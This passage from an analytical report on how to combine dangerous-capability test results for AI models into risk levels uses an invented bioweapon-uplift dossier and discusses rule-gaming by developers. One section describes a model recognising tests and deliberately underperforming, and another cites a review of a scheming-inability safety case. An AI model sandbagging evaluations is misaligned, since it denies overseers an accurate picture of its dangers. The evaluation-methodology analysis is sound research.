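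For each dossier, every grader should estimate how likely it is that the model has the capability and say which level they would assign. With only one of these answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether graders disagreed about the evidence or differed in how cautious they were. Each grader should also receive a few of the dossiers again a month later, so that the researchers can measure how often graders contradict themselves.

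Analysts should look for patterns in the graders' disagreements. If one grader always chooses exactly one level higher than another, they never agree on a level, but they rank the models in the same order and could probably resolve the difference by discussing where the boundary should be. If virologists were consistently less worried than security officials, averaging their grades would hide a disagreement worth investigating. Averaging is more useful when the differences are random.

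If each person graded all 30 dossiers and spent two hours on each, the study would take 2,400 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $480,000, plus the cost of preparing the dossiers and of the repeat gradings.

High agreement wouldn't prove that the graders were right. The researchers could include a few old, weak models that everyone accepts are harmless, and check that the graders give them a low level. Nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous, so the researchers would be better able to detect graders who set levels too high than graders who set them too low.

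## One set of results under several combination rules

A search found no published scheme that applies the genetics rules, GRADE or IARC's table to dangerous-capability tests. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on verifying AI systems, says the field has no framework for grading the strength of evidence from different kinds of verification. It proposes two rankings as a first attempt, but they rank verification methods in general, not test results about weapons or cyberattacks.

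### The nearest published attempts

The most closely related work is a review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because it did badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. That danger is different from weapons or cyberattacks, but the reviewers also had to decide what poor test scores prove.

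For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and answered with one of five grades: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, neutral, or disconfirmation. The poor scores gave moderate confirmation that the model doesn't reliably behave in the ways tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. A GRADE rater would similarly lower the certainty for indirectness.

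The reviewers didn't publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two graders found that grading made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the grades were "not directly useful". This is a reason to be cautious about using a points scale for AI tests.

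Some researchers do convert grades into likelihood ratios, but to estimate whether an AI system is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a method that gives each possible sign of consciousness a likelihood ratio, based on how strongly the sign supports the conclusion that the system is conscious and how demanding the sign is. Experts then estimate the probability that the system has each sign instead of having to answer yes or no, whereas a geneticist must decide whether a variant meets a criterion before counting its points.

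In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors use judgement rather than a fixed formula to combine test results, threat scenarios and expert opinion into broad bands of likelihood and severity. Each band is roughly ten times the one below. The assessors document their assumptions and reasoning.

The existing scales also can't simply be merged. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) warns that the genetics and GRADE scales measure related but different things. In genetics, "moderate" is the second-weakest of four strengths for a single item of evidence, while in GRADE it is the second-highest of four levels of certainty for a whole body of studies.

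### An invented dossier

This section compares the rules by applying each to an invented set of evidence on whether a model can help novices make a known biological weapon. The scores use the genetics points scale, with positive points for evidence that the model has the capability.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Quiz: the model scores above expert level on laboratory troubleshooting | +1 |
| Agent task: the model designs DNA fragments as well as experts do | +2 |
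| Red team: experts report that the model gave modest help | +1 |
| Uplift trial: 6 of 40 novices with the model succeed, and so do 6 of 40 without it | −1 |
| Total | 3 |

The points are guesses, because nobody has measured the strength of these tests. The trial is inconclusive. Novices had the same success rate with and without the model, but a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.35 to 2.8, so the model could nearly triple novices' success rate or cut it by about two thirds.

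| Rule | How it applies to the dossier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any single trigger, set at expert level | The quiz and the agent task both reach it | Crossed |
| All conditions required, including uplift in a trial | The trial shows no uplift | Not crossed |
| Genetics table of 2015 | One moderate and two supporting items aren't enough, and one item conflicts | Uncertain |
| Genetics points | 3 points, in the range from 0 to 5 | Uncertain |
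| GRADE | The trial starts at high certainty and loses two levels for imprecision | Low certainty, with no risk level |
| IARC's table, roughly translated | It depends on how the panel classifies the red team | Possibly or probably dangerous |
| Precautionary rule | Nothing rules the capability out | Higher level |

In the IARC result, the uplift trial stands for studies of people, the agent task for animal experiments and the quiz for evidence of a mechanism. A panel might grade the trial inadequate because it is so imprecise, the agent task less than sufficient because there is only one, and the quiz strong. That would put the model in Group 2B, "possibly". But the red team also consisted of people using the model. If the panel counts its report as limited evidence from people, the model moves to Group 2A, "probably". The panel would have to decide whether to count the report this way before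 using the table, and IARC's rules weren't written for red teams.

### What changes the answer

With the genetics odds, three points give a probability of 50 per cent if the grader starts at 10 per cent, and 90 per cent if the grader starts at 50. Changing one or two scores has these effects:

| Change to the dossier | Points | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 50% | 90% |
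| The trial counts as 0 | 4 | 68% | 95% |
| The quiz is dropped as a duplicate of the agent task | 2 | 32% | 81% |
| Both changes | 3 | 50% | 90% |

The starting probability matters most. Raising it from 10 to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by nine, as much as all the results in the dossier combined. A grader who starts at 50 per cent ends at 90 per cent, which geneticists call "likely", even though the dossier's three points count as "uncertain" on their scale.

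Two organisations could easily start that far apart if one is testing its first capable model and the other is testing the successor to a model that has probably crossed the threshold. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold, so even 50 per cent would be a low starting point for a stronger model from the same company.

The change to the trial's score resembles a disagreement over the 153-person laboratory trial, which one developer reads as evidence against uplift and another as no evidence either way. Arithmetic can settle some of this disagreement. In the invented trial, twelve novices succeeded, six in each group. If the model makes no difference, each success is equally likely to come from either group, and a 6–6 split has a probability of about 23 per cent. If the model doubles the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should come from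 the group with the model, and the probability falls to about 11 per cent. The result is therefore about half as likely if the model doubles success as if it makes no difference, which is worth −1 point.

A developer may worry about a smaller effect than a tripling of the success rate. If the model raises the rate by 50 per cent, a 6–6 split has a probability of about 18 per cent, and the trial counts only a third of a point against the capability, which rounds to 0. For a tripling, it would count more than two points against. Two graders who score the trial −1 and 0 may therefore agree about the trial but disagree about how much uplift would be dangerous. These figures are approximate and are most accurate when success is rare.

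Dropping the quiz resembles the geneticists' rule that several agreeing computer predictions count only once. A grader might also drop it because the questions are secret, as IARC sets aside unpublished studies. The arithmetic is the same either way, but publishing the questions would resolve only the objection about secrecy, not the one about double counting.

The two changes cancel out when made together. If one grader counts the quiz and treats the trial as evidence against the capability, while another ignores both, each would report three points. A reader who saw only the totals would think the graders agreed.

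### When a point changes the decision

These differences don't always matter to what a developer should do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research laboratory, puts the cost comparison behind precautionary decisions in terms of odds. If L is the cost of deploying a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only if:

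odds that the model is dangerous ≤ 1 / L

The lowest probability in the table above is 32 per cent, or odds of about 0.48. If the worse mistake is at least 2.1 times as bad as the other, the developer should hold back under every scoring in the table.

But if the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, the dossier as scored lands at the cut-off, so a single point either way determines the decision. Graders can therefore expect their hardest arguments when the required response is drastic, such as halting development, and would do about as much harm as it would prevent.

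The same formula gives the amount of evidence a developer needs to clear a model. If L is 100, a dossier needs a total of −4 points when the starting probability is 10 per cent, or −7 when it is 50 per cent. In the invented dossier, only the trial is evidence against the capability.

### Tests that overlap

The points total is right only if each result adds something new. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They therefore didn't count the tests as eleven pieces of evidence.

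On the points scale, eleven independent failures at −1 each would lower a grader's probability from 10 per cent to about 1 in 28,000. Counting the nine similar tests as one leaves three pieces of evidence and a probability of about 1 in 82.

Overlap can be harder to see when tests cover different subjects. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they interpret a score. Methods for testing people usually treat mistakes as random and independent, but AI models make systematic mistakes that depend on wording, formatting and settings. A chemistry quiz and a virology quiz could therefore both give falsely low scores if they share a format that the model handles badly.

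The questions inside one test can overlap too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each family of similar questions, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. A 250-question quiz made up of ten families of 25, with ρ = 0.1, provides about as much information as 74 independent questions. Test designers can estimate ρ from the model's answers, but hardly any developers report it.

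When tests overlap, a grader should ask what each result adds once the others are known. Suppose 95 per cent of dangerous models and 46 per cent of harmless ones would beat experts on the quiz. A pass on its own is then worth about one point. But among models that have already matched experts on the agent task, the figures might be 95 and 85 per cent, since a harmless model that can design DNA fragments probably knows a lot of biology. The pass then adds only about a seventh of a point. The dossier's total falls to about 2.15 points. With a starting probability of 10 per cent, the final probability that the model is dangerous falls to 35 per cent.

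Bayesian networks can combine many results at once while representing which ones depend on each other or on a shared cause, such as general knowledge of biology. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them to combine data and expert estimates about the possible routes to an AI-assisted attack.

But somebody has to supply figures such as the 85 per cent. With no simplifying assumptions, a grader would need 2,046 probabilities for ten pass-or-fail results. A grader using a network needs far fewer, but only because the network's designer has assumed that most of the results don't directly affect one another. Where nobody can defend such assumptions, setting a maximum score for each group of similar tests, as in the draft genetics rules, is probably the best available substitute.

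### Tests that nearly every model passes

A pass on the quiz may have deserved a point when few models could pass it. If 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones now pass, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Evaluators can reset the evidence strengths for each generation of models and replace tests that have become too easy. SecureBio notes that researchers can keep a continuous record by running some of the same models on both the old test and the new one.

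That record compares the models without showing which of them are dangerous. When every leading model passes a test, the test may be too easy, or all the models may have the capability. Removing the quiz on the assumption that it is too easy would lower the invented model's probability from 50 to 32 per cent just because its competitors had improved. Removing tests for this reason could make a whole industry's models look safer as they became more dangerous.

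An evaluator who retires a test should name its replacement and keep the model's old risk level until the new results are in. This works only if a harder test exists. Leading models have already outperformed experts at virology troubleshooting, so a harder test may need to measure success in a real laboratory.

### Tests that nobody ran

A points rule normally gives a missing result 0 points, so a model can look safer because its developer ran fewer tests. If the developer in the example had never run the agent task, its model would have had one point and a probability of 19 per cent, instead of three points and 50 per cent.

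A better approach is to require a list of tests and report a range when a test is missing. If the agent task could have earned anything from −2 to +2 points, the dossier without it has between −1 and 3 points, which corresponds to a probability between 5 and 50 per cent. The range shows that the developer doesn't have enough evidence, and the developer can narrow the range by running the test.

This is hard on small developers, which may not be able to pay for an uplift trial. A list also can't include tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. *Declare and Justify* treats complete coverage of attacks as one of the assumptions behind any claim of safety, and proposes that regulators stop development if a developer can't justify it. A halt would give developers a reason to investigate, but Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't be well justified yet. If a regulator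 applied the rule strictly today, it could stop most frontier development, including work on harmless models.

### Low scores that may be misleading

If the next red team gets no dangerous help, the model may be unable to give it, or the team may have been bad at getting it. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. The evaluator also needs an estimate of how often the procedure would succeed on an acceptable model.

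Suppose a red team gets dangerous help from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it gets none from a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, or −3 points, which would cancel the whole invented dossier. Suppose instead that the team reports help from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of harmless ones. Then a failure to get help counts only about half a point against the capability, and a success adds almost nothing in its favour. The dossier's +1 for "modest help" is fair only if red teams report such help about twice as often for dangerous models as for harmless ones.

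Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate test. An expert who sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one after reading the previous reply has done one trial. A second trial requires another person to start again without knowing what the first one learned.

Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how their tests perform on those models. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much weight to give a failure. Publishing it would take little effort, although a reference model is useful only if it resembles the new model.

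Evaluators can also give themselves advantages that an attacker lacks. *Declare and Justify* suggests that they could use fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still can't get dangerous help, an ordinary user probably can't either. This argument fails for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker could fine-tune it too.

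None of this fully accounts for a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The reference model may try its best while the new one doesn't, so the positive control would make the test look better than it is. Running more tests doesn't help much either, because one decision by the model could lower all the scores.

Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous models would recognise the tests and fail all of them on purpose. Even if every harmless model also fails them, no number of failures can reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by more than a factor of 20, or about four points. A grader who started at a 50 per cent probability of danger could never get below about 4.8 per cent. A sensible rule would therefore limit the total credit for low scores, however many there are. The limit would have to be a guess, since nobody knows whether the right figure is 5 per cent or much higher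 or lower. SecureBio describes the problem as not yet conclusively solved.

### Strengths with no dangerous models to check them against

Without models known to be dangerous, nobody can check the strengths of biological tests as geneticists check theirs. The invented dossier multiplies the odds by 2.08 for each point, a ratio that came from making sense of the genetics table, and there is no reason it should suit AI tests. The resulting uncertainty is large. From a starting probability of 10 per cent, three points raise the probability to 27 per cent if each point multiplies the odds by 1.5, and to 75 per cent if each multiplies them by 3.

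GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network on every completed run, so cybersecurity researchers could now check which cheaper tests would have identified them. Two models are far too few for calibration, though. A cheap test that flagged both might still catch only 16 per cent of such models, and these two are so closely related that they barely count as separate cases.

For biology, a developer could train a reference model on dangerous material, but this would create the kind of model the tests are meant to guard against. The reference model might also pass the tests differently from one that acquired the skill in ordinary training. Expert estimates, like those in the consciousness model, are safer, but they show what experts believe, which isn't the same as calibration.

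A more modest option is to use the strengths only to rank the evidence. Naik and colleagues do this in their scheme for AI agents, where the credit for each kind of evidence reflects the strength of the check behind it. They say this credit isn't a probability. A developer could likewise rank a good laboratory trial above a quiz without claiming that it counts exactly four times as much. That is more honest, but the developer would still need a combination rule, because a ranking doesn't determine how many quizzes should outweigh one trial.

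*Declare and Justify* notes that evaluators could gain confidence by building a record of accurate forecasts, but that they have no such record and may have only a few more generations of models in which to build one before dangerous models appear.

### Choosing tests to suit the rule

Once a rule is public, a developer can plan its testing around it. In the invented dossier, two more inconclusive trials at −1 each would reduce the total from three points to one, and the probability from 50 to 19 per cent. Small trials are nearly always inconclusive, so a developer that wanted a lower score would do best to run the cheapest trials.

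This loophole is easy to close by making the strength of a trial depend on its size. If one of five people succeeds in each group, the probability of that even split is 50 per cent when the model makes no difference and about 44 per cent when it doubles the success rate. The trial therefore counts as about a sixth of a point against the capability, rather than a whole point.

Other rules encourage developers to game the result in other ways. If meeting any one condition is enough to trigger the rule, the developer gains by running fewer tests or harder ones. If every condition must be met, it can add one that its model is bound to miss. Under a precautionary rule, the developer no longer benefits from vague results, but it does benefit from any test that seems to rule the capability out.

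*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when a test is designed, but a developer could still choose a convenient test. Preventing this requires someone else to choose the test. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep their own unpublished tests, which would also make it harder to train a model for them. The drawback is that the public can't inspect the questions.

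### Rule or judgement

Experts reading the full dossier might notice, for example, that in the red team's transcripts the model solved the exact step where most of the novices in the trial got stuck. A rule that gives "modest help" one point would not count this, but a good virologist might consider it the most important fact in the dossier.

Kaur makes the related mathematical point that rescoring or aggregating test results cannot extract more information than they contain. A points total usually contains much less, because it discards the transcripts, the reasons for each failure and the order of events. If experts were unbiased and had plenty of time, they should do better than the total.

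Experts are often biased, however, and a developer can choose them as easily as it chooses its tests. Known rules are easier to exploit than private judgement, but the exploitation is also easier to detect. With a fixed rule, an outsider can at least see that two tiny trials lowered the score and object to them. If a panel gives the same trials too much weight in a private discussion, nobody outside will find out.

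With evidence this weak, the points rule seems most useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two graders who fill in the same table will quickly learn whether they differ about the quiz, the trial or the starting probability. The rule is much less useful for deciding whether the answer is 32 or 68 per cent, because the strengths could be wrong by enough to produce either figure. In a scheme like Wisakanto and colleagues', where the bands of likelihood are about ten times apart, both figures could easily fall in the same band, and the graders could spend their time on the starting probability instead.
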